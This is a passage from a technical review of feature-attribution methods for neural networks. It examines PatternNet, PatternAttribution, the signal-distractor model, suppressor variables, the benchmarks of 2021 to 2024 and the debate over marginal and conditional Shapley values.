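To combine the neurons, Kindermans and colleagues use the procedure that computes a gradient. It starts with a number at the chosen output neuron and works backwards. Each neuron multiplies the number it receives by its own weights and passes the products to its inputs, where contributions from different neurons add up. Neurons whose ReLU gave zero pass nothing back. PatternNet replaces w with a₊ in this procedure, and PatternAttribution replaces it with w⊙a₊. Neither uses a₋, because a neuron with a negative sum passes nothing back. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) implements both as an ordinary gradient computation with the weights replaced. Once the patterns are known, an explanation therefore takes about as much computation as a gradient.

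PatternNet estimates the detected signal and shows it as an image in the original colours, while PatternAttribution produces a heat map estimating how much each pixel contributes to the output through the signal. For the two-feature model, both methods give (1, 0), which PatternAttribution computes as (1, −1)⊙(1, 0).

The results differ when the model ignores an informative feature. Mauri and colleagues objected that, with the extra feature x3 = y, the filters (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) had the same pattern. PatternAttribution partly meets this objection because it gives (1, 0, 0) for the first filter and (0, 0, 1) for the second, but it no longer shows every feature that carries the information. PatternAttribution also doesn't help with a distractor that varies with the signal value. At a correlation of −0.5, the covariance rule returned (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the weights gives (0.5,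 0.5), which assigns half of the output to the suppressor.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows a practical advantage of learned patterns by comparing two networks that give identical outputs for the same handwritten digits, although one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives different maps for the two networks. PatternNet gives identical maps, and a root point from PatternAttribution also makes deep Taylor decomposition insensitive to the shift. With the linear estimator, the shift can't change the patterns, because adding a constant to a feature doesn't change its covariance with anything. The formula for a₊ with E[y] has an extra term that contains the average input, so learning the patterns again on the shifted images could change them.

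### The criterion ρ and two experiments on VGG-16

No one knows the true signal of a neuron in a trained image classifier. Kindermans and colleagues therefore judge an estimator by what it leaves behind. If it has captured the signal, the remainder should contain no information about y that a linear model could extract. Their criterion is

ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x))),

where the maximum is over all weight vectors v. In other words, one trains a second linear model to predict the neuron's output from the estimated distractor, and subtracts the correlation it achieves from 1. A perfect score is 1.

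In the two-feature example, the linear estimator leaves a residual of (ε, ε), which is uncorrelated with y, so ρ = 1. The filter-based estimator leaves y/2 + ε in both features. With unit variances, this residual has a correlation of 0.45 with y, so ρ = 0.55. If the distractor's standard deviation rises to 3, the correlation drops to 0.16 and ρ rises to 0.84, although the estimate is still 45 degrees from the pattern. A score close to 1 may therefore only mean that a strong distractor hides the leftover signal.

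Kindermans and colleagues measured ρ for the neurons of VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 dense layers. Convolutional layers apply small filters at every position of the image, and each neuron in a dense layer receives all outputs of the layer below. The researchers learned the patterns on half of the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the vectors v on the other half. They computed the scores on the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used to learn either the patterns or the vectors.

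Estimators with random directions removed almost none of the correlation. The filter-based estimator removed some in the first layer, but in higher layers it did little better than random directions. The linear and two-component estimators removed far more in all layers. They performed about equally well in all but one convolutional layer, and the two-component estimator was best in the dense layers. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that weights in VGG-16 mostly cancel distractors, and that DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation are based on a wrong assumption about where the signal lies.

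The result for the weights is informative because the filter-based estimator was not bound to score badly. The high scores for the learned patterns are less impressive, because both estimators score perfectly by construction on the images used to learn them. The remainder of the covariance rule always has zero covariance with y, and the formulas for a₊ and a₋ also make this covariance zero over all samples taken together. The experiment therefore tests only whether the patterns carry over to new images. Kindermans and colleagues also report that the linear estimator leaves considerable correlation in dense layers with ReLUs, which is puzzling because the criterion uses y before the ReLU, where the covariance should be zero. The remaining correlation must come from estimation error or from some difference between the formula and what they measured.

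Their second experiment tested whole heat maps. They divided each image into 9-by-9-pixel patches and ranked them by total attribution. Then they replaced up to 100 patches, about a sixth of the image, with their average colour, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the network's confidence in its original prediction should fall quickly.

The two-component estimator produced by far the fastest fall, followed by the identity estimator and then, slightly behind, the filter-based one. The linear estimator did worse than all three and beat only a random order. On ρ, however, the linear estimator had scored about as well as the two-component estimator in nearly all the convolutional layers, which make up 13 of the 16 layers, and had easily beaten the filter-based estimator.

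The neuron with x1 = y for positive y and x2 = −y for negative y shows one reason for the disagreement. The linear pattern leaves a remainder of |y|/2 in both features, which has no correlation with y, so ρ = 1 even though the pattern is wrong whenever the neuron is active. The criterion averages over active and inactive samples, but the backward pass uses only active neurons. The criterion also evaluates each neuron separately, while a heat map depends on how errors combine across 16 layers. The experiments don't show how much each of these differences contributes to the disagreement. Using the linear estimator only in the convolutional layers and the two-component estimator in the dense ones would have been a simple check. A good ρ for every neuron doesn't guarantee a good heat map by the deletion test. The identity estimator came second in that test even though it includes every distractor,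 so success there doesn't prove that the pattern is right.

Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, repeated the deletion test with more rival methods, again on VGG-16 and the 50,000 validation images. PatternAttribution did about as well as several methods that average gradients over altered inputs. It also did about as well as Guided Backpropagation, even though the ρ experiment had counted against that method's assumption about the signal. The large margin in 2017 was therefore only over the other three estimators. Deletion tests have problems, which are part of the wider dispute over faithfulness, but on this evidence the learned patterns bring no clear gain over a method that uses only the weights.

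### Why ρ does not identify the signal

Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, found a gap in the criterion that appears even with a single linear neuron. Take an estimator that returns the true signal s plus any multiple m of the distractor d:

S_m(x) = s + m·d.

The remainder of S_m is x − S_m(x) = (1 − m)·d, which is again pure distractor and uncorrelated with y, so S_m gets a perfect score for every m. In the two-feature example, m = 100 gives the estimate (y + 100ε, 100ε), which is almost entirely distractor. With m = 1, the estimator is the identity and the remainder is zero, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but a zero remainder contains no information about y. Kindermans and colleagues did not include the identity estimator in their ρ experiment.

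Harbecke and colleagues propose an amended criterion:

ρ′(S) = max_v₁ corr(w·x, v₁·S(x)) − max_v₂ corr(w·x, v₂·(x − S(x))).

The new first term is meant to measure how much distractor is left in the estimated signal. They leave tests of it to future research, but it doesn't close the gap. Since v₁ may be any weight vector, it may equal w, and then

w·(s + m·d) = y + m·0 = y.

For all m except 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so ρ′ = 1. At m = 1, the second term is undefined. The amendment fails because a freely chosen linear model can cancel the distractor in the estimate, just as the original filter cancels it in the data.

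The gap does not invalidate the linear estimator. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that several estimators can meet their condition, and they derive the covariance rule only after assuming that the estimated signal is a fixed vector times y. This assumption excludes s + m·d, because the distractor varies while y stays the same. Among estimators of this form, only the covariance rule leaves a remainder with zero covariance with y. ρ therefore adds no independent evidence for the rule, because it only checks the condition from which the rule follows. When the distractor is correlated with the signal value, ρ can be higher for an incorrect pattern than for the true one. At a correlation of −0.5 in the two-feature example, the incorrect pattern (0.5, −0.5) scores 1, while the true pattern (1, 0) leaves a remainder of (ε, ε) and scores 0.5. ρ also does not detect the error in a₊ that comes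 from a distractor with a nonzero mean.

Harbecke and colleagues also applied PatternAttribution to a network that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The method highlighted pairs of words with clear sentiment and gave little or no score to function words. They judged these explanations by eye, so the experiment shows that the method runs on text and gives plausible results, but it does not show that the method finds the signal.

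### What happens when layers are stacked

Everything so far concerns one neuron. Combining neurons causes further errors, even when there are no ReLUs and the distractor satisfies every condition of the covariance rule. For example, the two-feature model can be written as two linear layers. The first computes h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2, and the second computes h1 − 2·h2. Since h1 = y + 2ε and h2 = ε, the output is still y.

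The pattern of the output neuron is (1, 0), which correctly shows that y is present only in h1. But h1 has covariance 3 with x1, covariance 2 with x2 and variance 5, so its pattern is (0.6, 0.4). PatternNet returns (0.6, 0.4) for the whole network. So does PatternAttribution, because both weights of h1 are 1. The correct answer is (1, 0), which both methods returned when the same function had one layer.

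The error arises because four fifths of the variance of h1 is distractor, which only the next layer removes. A pattern learned for h1 shows what drives h1, including distractors that later layers cancel. If a deep network removes its distractors gradually, the same error will occur in many neurons. Applying the covariance rule once, directly between the final output and the inputs, could avoid the problem, and gives (1, 0) here. But that produces one pattern for all images, and people usually want to know what the network detected in a particular image.

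Sixt and colleagues studied a different effect of depth: whether an explanation still depends on the later layers, which determine the network's decision. In many backpropagation methods, each layer multiplies the explanation by a matrix. If the product of these matrices comes close to *rank one*, it turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the sign or strength of the heat map, and rescaling the map for display removes the differences in strength.

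Their theorem shows that a product of matrices without negative entries converges to rank one if the sequence of matrices has a limit and that limit has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. For example, in the two-feature data, two neurons with the filters (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are 135 degrees apart, have the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. If every layer uses these patterns, the columns of the product are 27 degrees apart after two layers and 6 degrees apart after ten. Any non-negative values that enter at the top then give almost the same direction at the bottom.

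The theorem applies to deep Taylor decomposition and one common variant of LRP, but not to PatternNet or PatternAttribution in general, because their patterns can have negative entries. For PatternNet, Sixt and colleagues argue from the covariance rule, which multiplies each filter by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Repeated multiplication by that matrix turns almost any vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, and the rule performs one such step for every neuron. All patterns in a layer therefore tend to lean towards the same direction. In nearly all layers of VGG-16, the matrix of patterns stretched one direction more than six times as strongly as the next. The analysis omits the average-input term in the original formula for a₊, which would probably make the patterns even more alike.

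Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution converges, because known results about entry-by-entry products were not strong enough, so they measured convergence instead. For 200 images, they replaced the explanation at a late layer with random vectors, passed these back through the network and compared the resulting directions. For both PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors reached at least 0.99. PatternNet was among the fastest methods to converge, while PatternAttribution converged more slowly but still exponentially. Methods that converged also gave almost identical heat maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one. When the weights of the last layer were randomised, the PatternAttribution map changed sign.

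Sixt and colleagues concede that convergence may even be desirable for PatternNet, since the method is supposed to find a signal direction. But that would justify convergence only if the network had a single signal to find. VGG-16 distinguishes a thousand classes, and a direction that hardly depends on the chosen class cannot show what distinguishes that class. However, Sixt and colleagues' evidence on PatternAttribution is narrower than their proof for non-negative matrices, because it rests on a single set of learned patterns. These problems don't apply to a single linear model, which has no later layers for an explanation to ignore.

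The result also weakens the visual evidence from 2017. Kindermans and colleagues saw PatternNet's recovery of images close to the original as a strength. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) show in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that several other methods, including Guided Backpropagation and variants of LRP, approximately reproduce the input even when a network with one hidden layer has random weights. They offer this as an alternative to the rank-one explanation. Their analysis doesn't cover the pattern methods, but it shows that an untrained network can produce a sharp image resembling the input.

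Deep Taylor decomposition does not justify stacking either. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that if the root points stay constant for small changes of the input, the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root point. If the root points vary with the input, the way they vary affects what each layer passes down, and the theory can justify any explanation. PatternAttribution uses the root point x − a₊·y, which varies with the input. The justification for these root points must therefore come from the model of signal and distractor, which guarantees the right answer only for a single linear neuron.

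ReLUs cause one more failure, which Schwarzenberg and Castle demonstrate with a small network. It has the same signal and distractor directions as the two-feature example, but its output, 1 − ReLU(1 − z), stops rising once the signal value z exceeds 1. Beyond that point the ReLU is inactive and blocks the backward pass, so PatternAttribution gives x1 a score of zero, although x1 is the reason the output is high. To fix this, they compute PatternAttribution at many points on a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, average the results and multiply by the difference between the two inputs. This combination beat all the other methods in their deletion test.

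The combination loses part of the patterns' benefit. For a linear model with a reference input of zero, it returns w⊙a⊙x, which for the sample (1.7, 1.2) is (1.7, 0). The suppressor correctly scores 0, but the score of x1 includes 1.2 units of distractor, and the scores no longer add up to the output of 0.5. Schwarzenberg and Castle also left open whether their method always explains two networks the same way if they compute the same function. The two-layer version of the linear model shows that it does not, because its scores for the same sample are 0.6·1.7 and 0.4·1.2, or (1.02, 0.48).

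## Tests against known answers, 2021 to 2024

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark of artificial images whose informative pixels they had chosen in advance, a kind of test that was missing in 2016. Their paper, released as a preprint in 2021 and published in *Machine Learning* in 2022, compares more than a dozen explanation methods.

### A benchmark with 64 pixels

Each image has 8 by 8 pixels and is the sum of a signal, a distractor and noise:

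x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

The class y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the amount of distractor ρ is standard normal, and η is noise with random correlations between pixels. As in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the signal pattern a is in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor pattern d is in the upper left and upper right. The correct answer is the set of pixels where a is not zero. The right half of the image contains no signal, so any importance assigned there counts as an error.

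Wilming and colleagues scaled the signal, distractor and noise to the same overall size, then gave the signal a weight λ₁ of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08 and divided the rest equally between the other two. Even at λ₁ = 0.08, the distractor has a weight of 0.46 and about 33 times the total variance of the signal. For each level, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained logistic regression without a penalty on 800 images from each. The models classified almost every image correctly at the highest level, but did no better than chance on new images at λ₁ = 0.

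Some explanation methods need only a model's weights or outputs, while others, such as LRP and PatternNet, need a neural network. Wilming and colleagues therefore trained each classifier twice, once with a standard statistics library and once as a single-layer network. The two sets of weights were very similar but not identical, so small differences in score between the two kinds of method may come from the models rather than the methods.

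The researchers took the absolute value of every attribution and scored the resulting maps in two ways. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Maps that leave out informative pixels score lower, which can be unfair because a model may predict well without using all of them. The second, PREC90, is mostly unaffected by such omissions. It is the share of informative pixels among all pixels above a threshold, which is set so that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below it.

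### Results by method

The tests include several rival methods not yet described. *Permutation importance* shuffles the values of one feature across samples and measures how much the model's error rises. *LIME* generates artificial inputs around one sample, fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for them, and uses the linear model's weights as the explanation. *SHAP* approximates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. *FIRM*, the feature importance ranking measure, calculates the model's average output for each value of a feature and measures how much this average varies. For a linear model and normally distributed data, FIRM gives the same result as the covariance rule with each entry divided by the feature's standard deviation.

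Wilming and colleagues show most scores as plots. At the highest signal level, the maps for the whole model came out as follows.

| Method | AUROC | Importance where there is only distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance rule, PatternNet | close to 1 | little |
| PatternAttribution, FIRM | close to 1 | little |
| Correlation | somewhat lower, more variable | little |
| SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition, LRP | moderate | substantial |
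| Weights, gradient | lower than the pattern methods | substantial |
| LIME, permutation importance | about 0.6 | substantial |

PREC90 gave a similar ranking of the methods. Permutation importance and LRP gave the lower left corner, which contains only signal, less importance than the upper right, which contains only distractor. Wilming and colleagues say this suggests that such methods mainly show how the model extracts the signal, not where the signal is. PatternAttribution's error was milder. It found the signal in the lower left but gave much less importance to the upper left, where signal and distractor overlap, probably because it multiplies the pattern by the weights and a classifier can rely more on the cleaner corner.

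PatternNet and PatternAttribution again scored best on maps for single images, followed by the gradient. But their maps for single images closely matched their maps for the whole model and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. This has to happen with a single linear layer, because the patterns stay fixed after training and the image changes only the map's overall strength. It did no harm here because the signal was always in the same place.

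In a harder version of the test, the signal appeared only in the upper left corner, where the distractor covered all eight informative pixels. The methods that highlight suppressors had considerably lower PREC90 scores than before. The pattern methods and FIRM lost some accuracy too but still had the highest average precision, a measure better suited to cases with few informative pixels.

### The optimal weights and the zero for the suppressor

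Wilming and colleagues followed the benchmark in 2023 with an analysis of two features, which shows why the methods behave as they do. The data are

x1 = y + n1
x2 = n2,

where y is −1 or 1 and the unwanted variation n1 and n2 is normally distributed, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. This variation includes both distractor and noise. It has the covariance matrix Σ with rows (s1², c·s1·s2) and (c·s1·s2, s2²).

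For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix, the classifier with the fewest errors has the weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means. Here the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). Multiplying by it selects the first column of Σ⁻¹, which is proportional to (s2², −c·s1·s2). Dividing by s2² gives the familiar ratio of the weights:

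w ∝ (1, −c·s1/s2).

The classifier uses x2 to cancel unwanted variation in x1. The best linear estimate of that variation given x2 is k·x2, where k = c·s1/s2. Subtracting it from x1 gives the classifier's output, ŷ = x1 − k·x2, up to scaling.

The covariance rule needs the covariance of each feature with this output. For the suppressor it is

cov[x2, ŷ] = cov[x2, x1] − k·var[x2] = c·s1·s2 − (c·s1/s2)·s2² = 0.

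The classifier has already removed from x1 everything that x2 could linearly predict, and what remains cannot covary with x2. For the informative feature,

cov[x1, ŷ] = 1 + s1² − k·c·s1·s2 = 1 + s1²·(1 − c²).

The output variance has the same value, so the rule returns exactly (1, 0). The formula in the 2023 paper leaves out the signal variance of 1, but the result for x2 is the same.

The same holds for any number of features, because the optimal weights here have the same direction as those of unpenalised least squares. For those weights, the covariance rule gives the true pattern if the unwanted variation does not covary with the target. The rule was therefore certain to recover the true pattern in the 64-pixel benchmark with unlimited data. The experiment shows only that 800 images and imperfectly trained weights are enough to come close to that pattern.

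The scoring also favours the rule. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. In their linear data, that means a nonzero covariance, which is the quantity the rule estimates. The high scores therefore confirm that the estimator works under its own assumptions, but not that it explains a model better than a method with a different aim.

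### Which methods give the suppressor zero importance

Wilming and colleagues also derived formulas for most of the other methods on the two-feature problem. The table includes a few methods that were not in the benchmark. *Partial dependence* averages the output over the other features while holding one feature at a chosen value. *M-plots* do the same but average only over samples that have that value. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradient along a line from a reference input. A *counterfactual* is the smallest change to a sample that changes the decision. R² is the share of the target's variance that a model explains. The scores assume the output ŷ = x1 − k·x2.

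| Method | Score for the suppressor x2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance rule, PatternNet | 0 | x2 does not covary with the output |
| PatternAttribution | 0 | multiplies the weight by a pattern entry of zero |
| M-plots, FIRM | 0 | the average output is the same for every value of x2 |
| Shapley values of R², one model | 0 | multiplies the weight by the correlation with the target |
| Weights, gradient, DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation | −k | describe the function without using the data |
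| LIME | proportional to −k | its artificial inputs vary x1 and x2 independently |
| Partial dependence, SHAP with independent features | −k·x2 | average over x1 as if it had nothing to do with x2 |
| Integrated gradients | −k·(x2 − reference value) | multiplies the weight by a difference in x2 |
| Counterfactuals | a change proportional to k | the shortest way to the decision boundary is along w |
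| Deleting the feature | c²·s1² | removes x2 but keeps the variation in x1 that x2 cancelled |
| Permutation importance | 2·c²·s1² | breaks the link between x2 and x1 |
| SHAP with correlated features | usually not 0 | includes what x2 adds once x1 is known |
| Shapley values of R², retrained models | not 0 | the model with both features predicts better |
| LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | depends on the rule or root point | zero only if the root point removes the distractor correctly |

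All the nonzero entries become zero when c is zero, provided the chosen LRP rule or root point adds no error. The difference between the methods is clearest when comparing partial dependence with M-plots. Partial dependence measures the effect of changing x2 while x1 stays fixed, whereas M-plots measure the average output in real samples, where x1 changes along with x2 and that average stays the same.

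Using the correlations in the data is not enough, though. SHAP with correlated features uses them and still gives x2 a score, because part of a Shapley value is the real gain from adding x2 when x1 is already available. Wilming and colleagues had used this version of SHAP in the 64-pixel benchmark, where it also highlighted the distractor.

In the two-feature problem, deleting the suppressor increases the squared error by c²·s1², so a deletion test gives a map a higher score for highlighting it. A map that correctly shows only where the signal is can therefore score lower than one that also highlights suppressors. This may partly explain why PatternAttribution had no clear lead over Guided Backpropagation in the 2020 deletion test on image classifiers, although nobody knows which patches in those photographs were suppressors.

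Examples with only two features also make some methods look safer than they are. In the formulas from 2023, permutation importance always ranks the informative feature x1 above the suppressor x2. But a suppressor's score is twice its squared weight times its variance, and with many features its weight can be much larger than that of any single informative feature. This is consistent with the 64-pixel benchmark, where permutation importance ranked the distractor corner above the clean signal corner.

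### XAI-TRIS and non-linear problems

The 64-pixel benchmark and the two-feature analysis cover only linear models. To test the methods on non-linear problems, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, created images of 64 by 64 pixels containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes known from the game Tetris. A model has to tell images with a T-shape from images with an L-shape, or different combinations of the two. There are four problems:

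- In LIN, the T or the L appears at a fixed place, added to the background.
- In MULT, the shapes also have fixed places, but they change the background by multiplication.
- In RIGID, the shape appears at a random position and rotation.
- In XOR, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

The background is independent noise for each pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing produces suppressors, because a background pixel beside the tetromino then shares some noise with the pixels inside it. Clark and colleagues used 40,000 images for each dataset and trained two kinds of deep network on all four problems and logistic regression only on LIN. They strengthened the shapes until the models reached at least 80% accuracy.

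The study compared 16 explanation methods, including PatternNet and PatternAttribution, with simple image filters that don't use the model. One score was the share of the total attribution that falls on the tetromino pixels. Another, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the attribution would have to be moved to cover the tetrominoes evenly.

No method was best overall. Smoothed backgrounds led to worse explanations than independent noise in most cases. On RIGID with smoothed noise, an edge-detection filter beat nearly all the explanation methods.

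PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on LIN, as in the earlier benchmark, but less well on most of the non-linear problems. They did worst on RIGID, where the shape's position changes from image to image. This fits the 2021 observation that their maps for single images hardly depend on the image. A pattern averaged over the training data can show a shape more easily if it always appears in the same place.

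The two pattern methods performed best on XOR. Clark and colleagues explain that both methods tend to return the complete learned pattern with both shapes, and in XOR both shapes are always present. Their success may therefore be a lucky match between this tendency and the correct answer. The result also comes from only one of the two deep architectures. Clark and colleagues left out the convolutional networks because they did not train reliably on XOR in the software that the pattern methods required.

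The non-linear problems also show the benefit of applying the covariance rule neuron by neuron. In XOR, each pixel in the T or the L is bright in half the images of each class and dark in the other half, so its covariance with the class is zero. Computing the covariance between pixels and labels directly would give a blank map. But the output of a hidden neuron that responds when both shapes are bright covaries with the pixels in both, and PatternNet can pass this information down to the image. A direct calculation would also fail in MULT with noise backgrounds, because the shape changes a pixel's variance but leaves its mean at zero.

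XOR also causes trouble for the definition of importance. Clark and colleagues state that their informative pixels for XOR agree with the 2021 criterion, under which an important feature must be associated with the target. But each XOR pixel has the same distribution in both classes, so it is informative about the class only in combination with a pixel from the other shape. By the strict criterion, an XOR image would contain no important pixels. *XAI-TRIS* counts these pixels as important because the designers used them to define the class, which it allows as an alternative to a statistical association. A suppressor also has no association with the target and helps in combination with other features, yet the benchmark treats it as unimportant.

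The levels of difficulty are not directly comparable. The signal weight was 0.02 to 0.03 for LIN with noise backgrounds, but had to be 0.375 to 0.575 for RIGID so that the models could learn the task. Clark and colleagues warn that the shapes in RIGID stand out more than objects usually do in practice. Their prominence helps edge detectors and makes it harder to tell how much of a low score comes from the non-linearity. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) later used XAI-TRIS, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to test a newer method designed for suppressors.

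### Removing the correlations first

If correlations between features produce suppressors, one could remove the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues tested this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), using an 8-by-8-pixel version of XAI-TRIS. *Whitening* replaces the features with linear combinations of them that are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Some forms keep each new feature close to one original pixel, so one can still display the attributions as an image. Clark and colleagues tried four forms of whitening and also partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part of it that the other features cannot linearly predict.

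Three closely related forms of whitening raised the scores on smoothed backgrounds almost to those on independent noise, averaged over all methods and problems. Partial regression and a form of whitening that depends on pixel order helped less. The gains varied widely between explanation methods and models.

The ranking was different on the two-feature problem, where only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. All the forms of whitening left it with some weight. The most common form multiplies the data by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ_x, so the weights must change from w to Σ_x^(1/2)·w to produce the same output. The covariance rule would multiply them by Σ_x itself, so whitening moves the weights only part of the way from the filter to the pattern. In the first two-feature example, the filter is (1, −1), the whitened weights are about (0.89, −0.45),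 and the pattern is (1, 0). Whitening reduces the angle to the true pattern from 45 to 27 degrees.

Partial regression's success is less impressive than it looks. In the same example, the new first feature is x1 − x2, which equals y, so a model needs no other feature. The new second feature is x2 − x1/2 = (ε − y)/2. It has zero weight in the model, although its correlation with the target is −0.71. The model still uses the suppressor, x2, because it is part of the new first feature. Clark and colleagues add that the zero weight holds only when there are two features.

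### Watermarks on photographs

In all the designs so far, the distractor is independent of the class. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case where the distractor depends on the class. It uses three training sets made from 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. A translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

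Networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their classification AUROC was 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

Clark and colleagues then applied five popular methods (DeConvNet, integrated gradients, a form of SHAP and two variants of LRP) to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. For each importance map, they divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. Whether the photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variance in this ratio. The training set, which determined whether the network had learned to rely on the watermark, explained at most 3%. The methods also highlighted watermarks for networks trained without any. Clark and colleagues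 conclude that the maps mainly highlight conspicuous structures such as edges.

This result is more damaging than those from the tests with suppressors. One can defend a map that highlights a suppressor because the model uses it. Here the maps hardly differed between a network that depends on the watermark and one that doesn't, so they also failed to be faithful to the model. The test is limited because Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which removes any difference in sign.

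These experiments tested no pattern method, so they do not show whether PatternNet would do better than the five methods. The correlation between watermark and class is 0.6 in the unbalanced set and zero in the balanced one, so a covariance map computed from the labels would differ between the two sets. But the map would not use the network, so it could not show whether the network had learned the shortcut.

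### Distractors that correlate with the target

Even the watermark study does not test the main weakness of the covariance rule, because it counts a watermark that correlates with the class as informative. The other benchmarks would likewise count the distractor as informative if it depended on the class. The class-dependent part of the distractor could then equally well be described as signal, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two descriptions. The covariance rule adds this part to the pattern, and the result would count as correct in a benchmark that defines importance as association with the target.

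In the first two-feature example with a correlation of −0.5, the covariance rule returned (0.5, −0.5), although the true pattern was (1, 0). With this correlation, both features are associated with y, so the benchmark defines both as important. Both the covariance rule and the weights (1, −1) would therefore pass the test. Detecting the error requires information from outside the data, such as a record of which part of the image the experimenter added as a distractor, and a decision not to count that part as signal.

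Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. They consider a suppressor that contains a small amount of signal, x2 = δ·y + n2, and say its correct importance is unclear, except that it should not be zero. The covariance rule gives (1, δ). With s1 = s2 = 1 and c = 0.8, the optimal weights are proportional to (1 − 0.8·δ, δ − 0.8). At δ = 0.8 the weight of x2 is zero, although its correlation with the target is 0.62. Weights can therefore hide an informative feature as well as highlight an uninformative one, but a benchmark whose suppressors are all perfectly uncorrelated with the target shows only the second error.

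Penalties on the weights can also distort the pattern, even when the distractor is independent of the target, but Wilming and colleagues trained their linear models without them, as did Clark and colleagues in XAI-TRIS. The 2021 benchmark had 800 training images for 64 pixels, far more samples per feature than in most brain-imaging studies. The covariance rule's near-perfect scores therefore come from conditions that many of its users do not have.

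## The dispute over what a faithful explanation of a linear model should show

The benchmarks of 2021 to 2024 count any importance assigned to a suppressor as an error. Not everyone accepts this premise, because a model with the filter (1, −1) computes its output from both features, and an explanation that leaves out the second arguably describes a different model.

One sample from the two-feature example illustrates the dispute. If y = 1 and ε = 2, the features are (3, 2) and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. The average output is 0, so an attribution must divide a difference of 1 between the two features.

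### Two ways to leave out a feature

Most of the argument has been about Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. At each step, the expected output is based only on the features known so far. A model can't run with missing inputs, so someone has to choose what to substitute for the unknown ones.

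The *marginal* version, which some authors call interventional, draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values. If only x1 = 3 is known, x2 averages 0 and the expected output is 3. If only x2 = 2 is known, the expected output is −2. Whichever feature is added first, adding x1 raises the expectation by 3 and adding x2 lowers it by 2, so the scores are (3, −2). Chen and colleagues note that the marginal score in a linear model is always the weight times the feature's distance from its mean.

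The *conditional*, or observational, version draws the unknown features from samples that match the known ones. Samples with x1 = 3 have an average x2 of 1.5, so the expected output is 1.5. Samples with x2 = 2 have an average x1 of 2, so the expected output is 0. Adding x1 raises the expectation by 1.5 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, an average of 1.25. Adding x2 changes nothing if it comes first and lowers the expectation from 1.5 to 1 if it comes second, an average change of −0.25.

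In the marginal version, the suppressor x2 gets a score because the function subtracts it. In the conditional version, it gets one because it helps to interpret x1, although it is useless alone. Its conditional score is (y − ε)/4. When y = 1 and ε = 0, x2 is at its average but still receives a quarter of the output, because an average x2 means that the value of x1 is all signal. Over all samples, the typical size of the suppressor's score is 71% of the informative feature's in the marginal version and 45% in the conditional one.

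PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by the pattern and the signal value, which gives (1, −1)⊙(1, 0)·1 = (1, 0).

### The argument from the model

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal expectations are the correct definition. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The causal relations among the true features may be unknown, but the inputs certainly cause the output, because a computer calculates the output from them. Setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, and averaging the output over that distribution gives the marginal expectation.

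Their example against the conditional version is the function f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores its second input. The two features are always both 0 or both 1. For the sample (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average, and the conditional version attributes half of that to x2. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values also gave importance to body mass index, which was not in the model. The covariance rule does the same, as Mauri and colleagues objected.

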